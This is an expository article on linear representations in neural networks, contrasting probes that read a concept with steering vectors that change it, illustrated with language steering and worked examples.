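# Reading a concept and controlling it: linear decodability and linear causal control in neural networks

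## Concepts, activations, probes and steering vectors

A linear representation of a concept is a pattern in a neural network's internal numbers that simple arithmetic can detect or change. The network turns its input, such as a sentence, into long lists of numbers before it produces an output. Many concepts, such as the language of a text or the sex of the person it describes, are linearly decodable, meaning that a weighted sum of those numbers is enough to tell which value the concept has. Sometimes a concept can also be linearly controlled, meaning that adding one fixed list of numbers to the network's internal numbers changes the output in the expected way, so that a model about to write French writes Spanish. A concept can have either property without the other, though papers often treat the two as one.

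In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) define a concept as any factor of variation that can change in isolation. For example, a sentence can be translated from French to Spanish without changing its meaning, and "king" can be replaced with "queen" without changing the language. For simplicity, they consider only concepts with two values, and they order those values, as in French⇒Spanish or male⇒female, so that the sign of a direction is meaningful.

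### Inside a language model

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each token, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. All activations in a model have the same length, which is 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL and tens of thousands in some large models.

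*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a stack of layers that share one running vector, the residual stream. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP layers (small feed-forward networks) process each position separately. Each layer takes a linear projection of the residual stream as input and adds its output back. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. No single coordinate is special, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that touches it, would not change the model's behavior. This is one reason to look for concepts in directions rather than in individual coordinates.

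The addition is linear, but a change to an activation in the middle of the model passes through many nonlinear steps inside the layers before it reaches the output. A single weighted sum may therefore not describe the result.

At the last step the picture becomes simple again. After the final layer the model holds one vector for the whole context x, the embedding λ(x), and it has one fixed vector for every token y in its vocabulary, the unembedding γ(y). (The name "embedding" also commonly refers to the token vectors at the bottom of the stack; λ(x) is the vector at the top.) The dot product λ(x)·γ(y) is the token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

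P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), with the sum running over all tokens y′,

or, more briefly, P(y | x) is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Suppose that after "Long live the" the logit of "king" is 5 and that of "queen" is 3. Then "king" is e² times, or about 7.4 times, as probable as "queen". The sum in the denominator is the same for both tokens and drops out of the comparison, which leaves

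log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

So in every model of this form, the log-odds between any two tokens are a linear function of the final embedding, regardless of what the model has learned. The architecture guarantees no comparable linearity at earlier layers, where researchers do most of their probing and steering.

### Reading French and Spanish, and turning one into the other

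To read the concept French⇒Spanish, a researcher needs sentences in both languages and the activations they produce. FLORES, a collection of the same sentences in many languages, is a common choice. Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, ran 997 of its sentences through their models for each language they studied and recorded the activation at the last word. Each activation h comes with a label, 0 for French and 1 for Spanish in the present example. A linear probe is then a vector of weights w and a number b that give

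p(Spanish | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Training starts from arbitrary probe weights and adjusts them to lower the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p for the correct label. The language model's weights stay fixed. If the trained probe correctly classifies the language of sentences outside its training set, the concept is linearly decodable at that layer, and w is a reading vector for it.

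The language of a text is an easy concept to decode from activations. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (2025) reduces each final-layer activation to a single number, its position along the direction in which the activations vary most. A classifier given only that number distinguished pairs of languages with accuracies between 0.96 and 1.00. Accuracy was lowest for English and Spanish, which are closely related.

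A difference-in-means vector takes no training at all. The researcher averages the activations of the Spanish sentences, averages those of the French ones, and subtracts:

z = μ(Spanish) − μ(French).

Parallel text helps here because the subject matter of the sentences contributes about equally to both averages and mostly cancels. In *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) remove content explicitly. They average the activations over all tokens of a language except the first in each sample, then subtract the mean over all languages, which they take to represent content. To move a model from one language to another, they subtract the source language's vector from the target's. The content term cancels, leaving the difference between the two languages' means.

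Steering means adding such a vector to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αz.

The layers above then process h′ as usual. The researcher chooses the strength α, the layer and the token positions. Setting α = 1 shifts every French activation by the difference between the two averages, which moves the French average onto the Spanish one. A negative α shifts activations in the opposite direction. Michaelov and colleagues tried strengths of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 on a small Llama model, with English, Spanish and Hindi, and got the best results from difference-in-means vectors with α = 1 at a layer in the last third of the model. They counted a continuation as a success only if it was in the right language, well formed, and closer in meaning to the plausible ending of a story than to the implausible one.

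An example from Sterz and colleagues shows why the last requirement matters. They asked Llama 3.1 in German for the name of the star closest to the Earth and instructed it to answer in French. Without steering, the model answered "Proxima Centauri" in German. With steering, it answered in French but named the Sun. The Sun is the better answer, but the intervention was supposed to change only the language, and it also changed the content of the answer.

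Researchers sometimes use a probe's weight vector as a steering vector. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language steering, includes a method that trains a probe at every layer, on 100,000 activations in the target language and 100,000 in others, and then steers with the probe's weight vector w. In the French and Spanish example, this would mean using w in place of z. However, the probe is trained to separate two sets of activations, and its training doesn't test how adding w to an activation affects the output.

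### Three meanings of "linear representation"

Park and colleagues found three ideas in the literature under this one name, each with its own notion of which vector represents the concept.

The oldest meaning concerns pairs of words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that in the word vectors of a neural language model, the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between "man" and "woman". If all such pairs differ along one shared direction, that direction is a natural candidate for the representation of male⇒female. Park and colleagues call this the subspace meaning. It was unclear early on how far the regularity extends. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

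The second meaning is measurement, where a concept has a linear representation if a linear probe can predict its value. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the term "linear classifier probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They trained a separate classifier on each layer of a network and observed that the classes became easier to separate in deeper layers. They used the probes to study how the network's representation develops from layer to layer, and did not try to change its output through them.

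A concept's representation can also be defined by intervention, as the vector that changes the concept when added and leaves other concepts unchanged. Researchers had used such vectors in image generators for years, for instance to add a smile to a face, and in 2022 Subramani and colleagues used gradient descent to search for steering vectors in language models, with a separate search for each vector. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues computed the vectors without a search. They ran the model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the residual stream during a new run. The unsteered model had continued the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult, but the steered model continued it with "you are so beautiful and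 I want to be with you forever." With a vector for weddings, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding words at the best layer, against about 2% without it. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages the differences over hundreds of prompt pairs, which removes much of the noise that comes from using a single pair.

A single concept can satisfy all three, at least at the end of the network. Working with LLaMA-2, Park and colleagues computed a French⇒Spanish direction using only words and their translations, without training a probe. Its dot product with λ(x) separated passages of French Wikipedia from passages of Spanish Wikipedia, while the dot product with their male⇒female direction did not. To intervene, they first converted the word-pair direction into a second vector. They then added the converted male⇒female vector to the embedding of "Long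 live the". The most probable next word was "king" at strength 0 and "queen" at 0.2, and at 0.4 "king" was no longer among the top five.

Because of that conversion, Park and colleagues added a different vector from the one they used for reading. Their theorems connect the two vectors only at the final layer and under stated assumptions. They write that it is "not clear a priori" how the three ideas relate.

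### A hypothesis that most papers take as given

The claim that networks represent concepts in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar for the phrase and found 2 papers from 2022, 11 from 2023, 149 from 2024 and 447 from 2025. They trace this use of the phrase to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 Anthropic paper, which held that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. The claim can be read as covering all the features a network uses (the strong reading) or some of them (the weak reading).

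The strong reading has counterexamples. Some language models place the days of the week on a circle, and some recurrent networks store the position of a token in concentric shells. The weak reading is consistent with these cases, but Lee and colleagues object that it is consistent with almost any result, since its defender can always reply that a nonlinear feature is not one of the "some" it covers.

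Their survey sorts the literature into eight uses of the phrase. Four are empirical: supporting examples, counterexamples, studies of when the hypothesis holds, and statistical tests. Together they list 20 papers. Two others cover theoretical arguments for the hypothesis and critical discussions of its limits. In the last two, authors assume the hypothesis, either to prove a theorem or to choose a method. The methods category alone lists 38 papers, which cite the hypothesis to justify using a linear probe, a steering vector or a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations down into many candidate features). A few of these papers also appear in the empirical categories. The measurements in the methods papers remain valid even if the hypothesis is false, but the case for using a linear tool is weaker if nobody has tested the hypothesis for the model and concept at hand.

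In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) survey methods that first locate the representation of a concept and then modify it to steer the model. They write that the field's practical tools depend fundamentally on linear structure, but grant that the linear representation hypothesis remains unproven and that the evidence favours its weak form. However, they cite successful probes and successful interventions together as support for the hypothesis, as if either kind of result were evidence that both steps work.

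Lee and colleagues argue that claims of this sort should be narrower, and that a testable one names the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. Small changes in any of these can reverse the conclusion. Probes on a model trained on the board game Othello identified the discs with 62 to 75% accuracy when the feature was "black or white", and with 99% accuracy when it was "mine or yours". The place in the model matters too. Theory mostly covers the final layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why.

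They also ask authors to state whether they are claiming that the feature becomes linearly decodable between the input and the activation, or that the computation from the activation to the output uses it. A probe can support the first claim, but the second requires an intervention.

Language steering shows that changing a probe's output doesn't always change a model's text as intended. The main method of Michaelov and colleagues pushes each activation along the probe's weight vector, just far enough for the probe to assign the target language a high probability. In five of eight models, this produced acceptable text in the target language more often than a difference-in-means vector did. In EuroLLM, a model built for European languages, the method worked only for steering into English and from English into Spanish, and the difference-in-means vector did better overall. This may be because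 the two-way probe has to put all the model's other languages on one side or the other of its boundary. Or the probe may have found a boundary that separates the languages accurately but plays no part in choosing which one the model writes. When does a vector that can be used to read a concept also change it, and when can a vector that changes a concept be used to read it?

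## What it means to read a concept and what it means to control it

Linear decodability and linear control both come in degrees. "The language of a text is linearly decodable" may mean that a linear function separates the French from the Spanish sentences in one dataset. It may also mean that a probe recovers the language in new kinds of text without relying on a feature correlated with language, such as sentence length. Claims of control range from a small shift in a few token probabilities to a reliable change in the text that affects nothing else. The table lists these claims, roughly from weakest to strongest, with a test for each.

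| Property | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | A linear function separates the classes in one dataset | Fit a probe and count its errors |
| Reading | The probe does more than memorize | Compare it with a probe that learns random labels |
| Reading | The probe works on new data | Score it on words, topics or entities absent from training |
| Reading | The probe doesn't rely on a correlated concept | Hold the correlated concept fixed |
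| Control | Adding the vector shifts the output | Compare with no steering and with random vectors of the same length |
| Control | The shift grows steadily with α | Try a range of strengths |
| Control | Other concepts stay the same | Measure those concepts too |
| Control | The effect holds across contexts | Score each input separately, including new kinds of prompt |
| Control | The text stays fluent | Judge whole generated texts |
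| Control | The behavior depends on the direction | Remove the direction and check whether the behavior disappears |

### From separable classes to a readable concept

A linear classifier can easily separate the classes in one dataset, because activations have thousands of coordinates and labeled datasets are often small. In p dimensions, a linear function can separate up to p + 1 points in general position under any labeling, even a random one. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training probes for steering, tested six datasets at 28 layers and found that a linear classifier separated the training data perfectly in 152 of the 168 dataset-layer pairs. On HateXplain, a dataset of posts labeled for hate speech, the classifier separated the training posts perfectly at 26 of the 28 layers, but the paper's own probe classified only 74 to 79% of held-out posts correctly, even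 at the best layer of each of six models.

Held-out accuracy can mislead too, if the probe has memorized something that recurs in the test set. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that labels "walk" a verb because it recognizes the word, without any information about the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe could achieve like this. They worked with ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks, and with 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred, so that "walk" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn such labels only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. The selectivity of a probe is the difference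 between two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Accuracy on the real tags doesn't distinguish the two probes, even though the second can learn labels that have nothing to do with grammar almost as well. Dropout, a common way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised it to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

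*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes selectivity on the grounds that the best strategy in a control task is pure memorization, with a guess at the most frequent tag for unknown words. In the control task a word like "love" is always a noun or always a verb, whereas in English it can be either, so the control is a different kind of problem from the real task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that uses prompts instead of a separate classifier scored 74.48% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. It was the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation can't contain random labels. An activation usually encodes which word it stands for, and in the control task the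 word determines the label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. Memorization then increases the number of bits even when it is accurate.

Random word labels also can't rule out a correlated concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, goes too far in taking high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Suppose every Spanish sentence in a dataset is longer than every French one. A probe that detects length would do very well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity would be high.

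Ruling out a correlated concept requires a control designed for that concept. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict, from a hidden state in a model's chain of thought, whether patching that state (copying it into another run) will succeed. Patching works more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. As a control, the paper shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but breaks the link between a particular state and its outcome. All 50 real probes beat their controls. The average gap in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, was 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore doesn't explain the result, though some other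 correlated factor still might.

How new the test data has to be depends on the claim. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) trained probes to predict a city's latitude and longitude from the activation at a token in a prompt that names it. They tested the probes on cities absent from training, so memorized locations couldn't help, and the coordinates were decodable in all 17 of their models. Other results were weaker on new data. Neurons that seemed highly selective for one concept separated it from the rest by about six standard deviations on the data used to pick the neurons, but by only about two on fresh data. Some separated their concept less well on fresh data than neurons selected for made-up concepts did.

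A probe that passes all of these tests still describes only the activation. It is trained to predict labels the researcher supplies, and the model's later layers may not respond to the pattern it finds. An activation can contain information that those layers don't use. This information may be a by-product of another computation, or an earlier layer may have used it. It can remain in the residual stream, so a probe can detect a concept long after the model has stopped using it.

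### From a shifted output to control

To show that a vector does anything specific, a researcher needs to compare it with other vectors, since any large push on an activation will disturb the output. Wu and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector for Paris from sentences about Paris and neutral sentences. They added it while the model processed neutral prompts and measured

m = log p(Paris tokens) − log p(Tokyo tokens).

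A concept passed their test if its own vector raised m, the vector for the contrasting concept lowered it, and random vectors did neither.

For small strengths, m should change in proportion to α. If g is the gradient of m with respect to the activation h, then

m(h + αv) ≈ m(h) + α g·v.

The approximation holds only near α = 0, because the later layers are nonlinear. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the effect rose with steering strength, peaked at a low or intermediate strength, and then fell as stronger steering damaged the model's whole output distribution. Measuring the effect at a single strength therefore gives little information about how it varies with strength.

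Steering strengths are also hard to compare between models. Across five sizes of the Qwen3 model, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the raw steering vector's length varied from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, so the same α was a much larger intervention in some models than in others. Wu and colleagues rescaled the vectors to a fixed fraction of the activation's length, but the results at one hand-picked layer and strength were still erratic. The share of concepts that passed was 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 from the smallest model to the largest. When they chose the layer and strength on one set of concepts and tested on others, the shares were 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75. A vector that fails at one setting may work well at another, so a claim that a concept can't be steered should be based on a search over layers and strengths.

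Comparing Paris with Tokyo doesn't measure the text's tone, language or accuracy, which might also change. For instance, steering Llama 3.1 into French also changed its answer about the nearest star. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that some interference is unavoidable. A space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so if a model represents more than d independent concepts, some of their directions must overlap, and a push along one will move another. The concepts then can't all be perfectly isolated at once, but the side effects could still be small, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many almost orthogonal directions.

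A steering vector can raise the probability of the right next word and still ruin the paragraph, so evaluating it requires judging whole texts. Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, cites several studies in which high steering strengths degraded the text.

### Steering that works on average and fails on single inputs

An average effect can hide prompts on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. If a vector meant to raise m raises it by 2 on 70 prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 30, the mean effect is still +1.1.

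Daniel Tan and colleagues showed in 2024 that a steering vector with the intended effect on average can have little effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs. How often this happens depends heavily on the behavior and the dataset, and they couldn't steer some behaviors at all. Their vectors also often failed when the prompt changed.

Braun studied why steering is more reliable for some behaviors than others. He steered Llama 2-7B-Chat with difference-in-means vectors on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. Steering was more reliable for behaviors where the individual activation differences in the training data pointed in similar directions. It was also more reliable where the positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering vector. His explanation is that many behaviors don't have a linear representation, so a single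 vector approximates them poorly.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues keep the assumption that concepts are linear and put the failures down to overlap between them. Let r be the model's current state and r_c a state that produces fluent text with the desired concept. The ideal push for this input is

v_d = r_c − r = α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + … + αₙaₙ,

where each a is the direction of one concept. Every term has a part along v_d and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular parts must cancel, since the sum is v_d itself. A steering vector averaged over many inputs won't match the ideal push for any one of them exactly, and the mismatch contains an uncancelled mixture of concepts. If the target concept dominates this mixture, the mismatch helps. If other concepts dominate, it weakens or blocks the effect. The size of the mismatch can be estimated from the two vectors, but its composition can't, because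 different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same v_d. On this account, nobody can predict from the difference vector alone whether steering will work on a particular input, even when the average trend is clear.

Both explanations predict variation between inputs, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. There is also some dispute about the evidence for Braun's explanation. Gao, Zhang and colleagues point to later work in which the separation of the training examples did not consistently predict how well steering worked.

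### Adding a direction and removing it

Steering by addition tests whether a direction is sufficient. The researcher starts with inputs on which the behavior is absent, adds αv and checks whether it appears. A test of necessity starts with inputs on which the behavior is present and removes the activation's component along the direction:

h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂, where v̂ is v scaled to length 1.

A direction can pass the addition test and fail the removal test, or the reverse. If adding either of two directions makes a model write Spanish, removing just one may change nothing. Removing a direction that all the model's fluent text depends on would stop it from writing Spanish, but adding more of that direction wouldn't turn English text into Spanish.

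Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used removal to find out whether BERT, a model that predicts words from the context on both sides, uses the grammatical information that probes find in it. One direction is rarely enough to remove a property, because a new probe can often recover it from the remaining dimensions. They therefore trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations on to the part of BERT that predicts words. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. (The words were visible in the input, which makes this an easy task.)

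| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
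| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't need at this point. The probe found the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer, yet removing the information slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well, but phrase boundaries alone show that good decodability doesn't imply use.

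The random directions in the last column matter because deleting anything from an activation can do harm. Deleting the 264 directions for coarse part-of-speech tags lowered BERT's word accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 points for 264 random directions. The evidence for dependency labels is weaker, because removing them meant deleting 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random ones did nearly as much harm.

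In a second check, Elazar and colleagues tested whether removing the target property had also removed information correlated with it. They gave the correct labels back to the edited model as extra inputs and retrained the layers above. Word accuracy returned to between 93 and 97% for every property except dependency labels, where it reached only 74%. The retraining itself accounts for some of the recovery, since it also improved the unedited model by 3 to 4 points.

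The result for phrase boundaries depends on whether the word BERT must predict is hidden. When Elazar and colleagues hid it, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. These losses are small, but larger than those from removing random directions. The procedure also removes only what a linear probe can find, so the model might still use phrase boundaries that are encoded nonlinearly. The experiment therefore shows only that BERT can predict visible words without linearly decodable phrase boundaries in its final activations.

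### Many vectors with the same effect

A successful steering experiment shows that a vector can change the model's behavior in the intended way. Many other vectors may do so equally well, so the experiment does not establish that this vector is the model's representation of the concept.

This follows from the first-order approximation above, in which a vector's effect on one input depends only on g·v. If activations have 4,096 dimensions, the vectors that share a given value of g·v fill a space of 4,095 dimensions. Each further prompt has its own gradient and adds at most one more condition, so a test with a few hundred prompts still leaves thousands of dimensions undetermined. Measuring side effects, fluency and behavior at higher strengths narrows the choice of vector.

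In *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (2024), Jacob Goldman-Wetzler described a search for vectors that make a language model write code, with each new vector required to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. One possible explanation for why so many orthogonal vectors work is that they all contain a little of one "true" direction. The squares of their cosines with that direction can't add up to more than 1, so if 800 vectors share it equally, each has a cosine of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. Each would be almost perpendicular to the direction that causes the behavior and would need a large norm to have an effect. Alternatively, there may be no single true direction, and the later nonlinear layers may turn many different changes in activations into similar states. The behavior alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

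Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer a general proof. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the output logits with respect to the activation. If some nonzero vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ change the output by the same amount to first order. Since v₀ can have any length, there are infinitely many equivalent steering vectors. The algebra is correct, but the proof depends on such a v₀ existing. Models have far more output tokens than activation dimensions (about 50,000 against 4,000 in the paper's example), so J could have full rank, in which case only the zero vector satisfies the equation. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue from earlier work that the effective rank is lower, but they didn't measure it. Moreover, J differs from prompt to prompt, and their definition of equivalence requires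 v₀ to have no effect on any of them.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are less convincing than their argument. They steered two models towards formality, politeness and humor, and compared each steering vector with the same vector plus a random orthogonal component. The two scored almost the same, but random orthogonal vectors alone also reached 96 to 101% of the original vector's score. They read this as strong evidence of equivalence. It could equally mean that the scores, which came mostly from counting words typical of formal, polite or humorous text, barely changed with steering. Venkatesh and Kurapath had also predicted that the two versions' scores would be highly correlated, but the correlations were between about 0 and 0.4. In a further test with four kinds of prompt, the versions differed by 0.21 to 0.63 standard deviations, all above the 0.2 limit they had set for a negligible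 effect.

Stronger evidence comes from Braun's thesis, which compared seven ways of writing the training prompts for the same behaviors. The resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well, so none of them can be singled out as the vector for the behavior.

### When the probe's score becomes the target

The RAPTOR paper measures reading carefully but tests control only weakly. RAPTOR, short for Ridge-Adaptive Logistic Probe, is a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. Gao, Zhu and colleagues tune the size of the penalty on separate validation data. At its best layers, the probe averaged 86.6% held-out accuracy over six models and six datasets. Its direction was fairly stable: when they retrained it repeatedly, each time leaving out a random fifth of the examples, the typical cosine similarity between the resulting vectors was 0.90.

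They then used the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, as a steering vector v = w/‖w‖ and let the probe determine the strength. If the probe's logit for an activation is s = w·h + b, steering changes it to

w·(h + αv) + b = s + α‖w‖.

Setting α = (t − s)/‖w‖ is enough to reach a target logit t. Their target probability was 0.9999, a logit of about 9.21. For an activation with logit s = −3 and a weight vector of length ‖w‖ = 2, α would be 12.21/2, or about 6.1.

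With this rule, Gao, Zhu and colleagues report a success rate of 1.000 in all eight settings, which covered truthfulness, hate speech, sarcasm and sentiment. The rate couldn't have been much lower, because the formula solves for the strength at which the probe gives the desired answer. The formula would do the same for a probe trained on random labels. It also doesn't limit how far the activation moves. The median strengths were between about 4 and 12, but the largest strength was 249.

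The paper acknowledges that success on the probe's scale doesn't guarantee good text, and it tests the output separately. The researchers steered the sentiment of 300 continuations of neutral prompts about movies, and a language model judged the results without being told which method had produced them. Every method produced valid output for 160 of the 300. On these, the average score for the target sentiment was 1.74 out of 10 without steering, 2.14 with vectors from a competing method and 2.88 with RAPTOR. Quality and naturalness stayed near 7.9. The output moved in the right direction, but not far, and the comparison had no random vectors. On the judge's separate scale for overall steering success, RAPTOR scored 6.05, compared with 5.61 for text without steering.

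Michaelov and colleagues, who also steered just far enough to satisfy a probe, judged success by the generated text. RAPTOR's sample outputs show that satisfying a probe doesn't guarantee the intended text. In the setting meant to steer neutral text towards hate speech, the model wrote, "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society."

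## Why the vector that reads a concept differs from the vector that writes it

RAPTOR steers with a probe's weight vector, which can go wrong even in a network that represents every concept perfectly linearly. A probe's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object, and they point in the same direction only under special conditions.

### Displacements and linear functions

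A steering vector is a displacement from one activation to another, and it belongs to the same vector space as the activations, V. A probe takes an activation and returns a number. These linear functions belong to a different space, the dual space V*. Both spaces have d dimensions, so a computer stores steering vectors and probes as d numbers each, and nothing prevents a program from adding a probe's numbers to an activation.

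The difference shows when the coordinates change. Suppose a hiker walks 2 kilometers up a slope that rises 50 meters per kilometer. In meters, the walk is 2,000 and the slope is 0.05. The number for the displacement has grown a thousandfold and the number for the slope has shrunk a thousandfold, so their product, a climb of 100 meters, stays the same. In several dimensions, an invertible matrix A takes the place of the conversion factor. If every activation h becomes Ah, then

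v → Av for displacements, and w → (A⁻¹)ᵀw for probes.

The inverse transpose keeps the probe's output the same, because wᵀA⁻¹Ah = w·h.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule that converts probes into displacements consistently in all coordinate systems is the one that always returns zero. To see why in two dimensions, take the probe w = (1, 0), which reads the first coordinate, and suppose a rule converts it into the displacement (p, q).

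- Doubling the second coordinate of every activation doesn't affect the probe, so the rule must still return (p, q). But the same displacement is now (p, 2q), so q must be 0.
- Adding the first coordinate to the second doesn't affect the probe either, but it turns (p, 0) into (p, p). So p must be 0 too.

A probe divides the space into parallel sheets, with the same score everywhere on a sheet. It determines the difference in score between sheets, but not the direction in which to move from one to the next. An inner product provides a direction by defining which one is perpendicular to the sheets. Anyone who adds a probe's weights to an activation is moving in the direction that is perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, in whatever coordinates the model happens to have.

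Using the dot product to treat a probe as a displacement works under rotation, because the inverse transpose of a rotation is the rotation itself. Stretching the whole space by a factor s makes displacements s times longer and probes s times shorter, so their directions still match but their lengths don't. Yao and colleagues therefore consider comparing a probe with a steering vector by cosine similarity to require a weaker assumption than adding the probe's weights to an activation. Kenneth Li and colleagues, who steered a model towards truthful answers in 2023, set the length of each push by the spread of the activations along the chosen direction. Yao and colleagues note that this makes the push adapt correctly to a change of scale. When the direction comes from a probe, though, using it as a displacement still depends on the dot product.

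One objection is that a trained model comes with particular coordinates, so its geometry in those coordinates is a fact about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but want evidence that the geometry is stable across training runs before anyone generalizes from it. The coordinates are plainly arbitrary in some parts of a transformer. For example, an attention layer compares a query vector q with a key vector k through the product q·k. In the basic design, multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose preserves every such product, and therefore the model's output, but can change the cosine between two keys. This change doesn't affect the residual stream, so the objection is stronger there. But using the dot product in the residual stream still means assuming which displacement goes with which probe, and Park and colleagues replace it with their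 causal inner product.

### An example with two concepts

Suppose activations have only two coordinates and carry two concepts, with f₁ for how Spanish a text is and f₂ for how formal it is:

h = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, where a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8).

The vectors a₁ and a₂ are the encoding directions, meaning what one unit of each concept contributes to the activation. An exact reader for f₁ must give 1 on a₁ and 0 on a₂, and an exact reader for f₂ must do the opposite. Only two vectors meet these conditions:

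b₁ = (1, −0.75) and b₂ = (0, 1.25).

The table shows what happens to the concepts, as the exact readers measure them, after adding each vector to an activation.

| Vector added | Change in f₁ | Change in f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | +1 | 0 |
| b₁ | +1.5625 | −0.9375 |
| 0.64 b₁ | +1 | −0.6 |

Adding a₁ makes the text more Spanish without changing its formality. Adding b₁ makes it more Spanish but also less formal, even though the cosine between a₁ and b₁ is 0.8. In the last row, b₁ is scaled to raise f₁ by exactly 1 and f₂ still falls by 0.6, so the strength of the addition doesn't explain the change in formality.

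The side effect comes from the same part of b₁ that makes it useful for reading the concept. In the encoding directions, b₁ = 1.5625a₁ − 0.9375a₂. The second coordinate of b₁ cancels formality's contribution to the first coordinate when we use b₁ to measure an activation, but it moves the activation towards informality when we add b₁ to it.

Using a₁ as a probe fails in the opposite way. Its output is a₁·h = f₁ + 0.6f₂, so it would score formal texts as more Spanish than they are. If the two concepts are independent and vary equally, its correlation with f₁ is 0.86, whereas b₁ recovers f₁ exactly.

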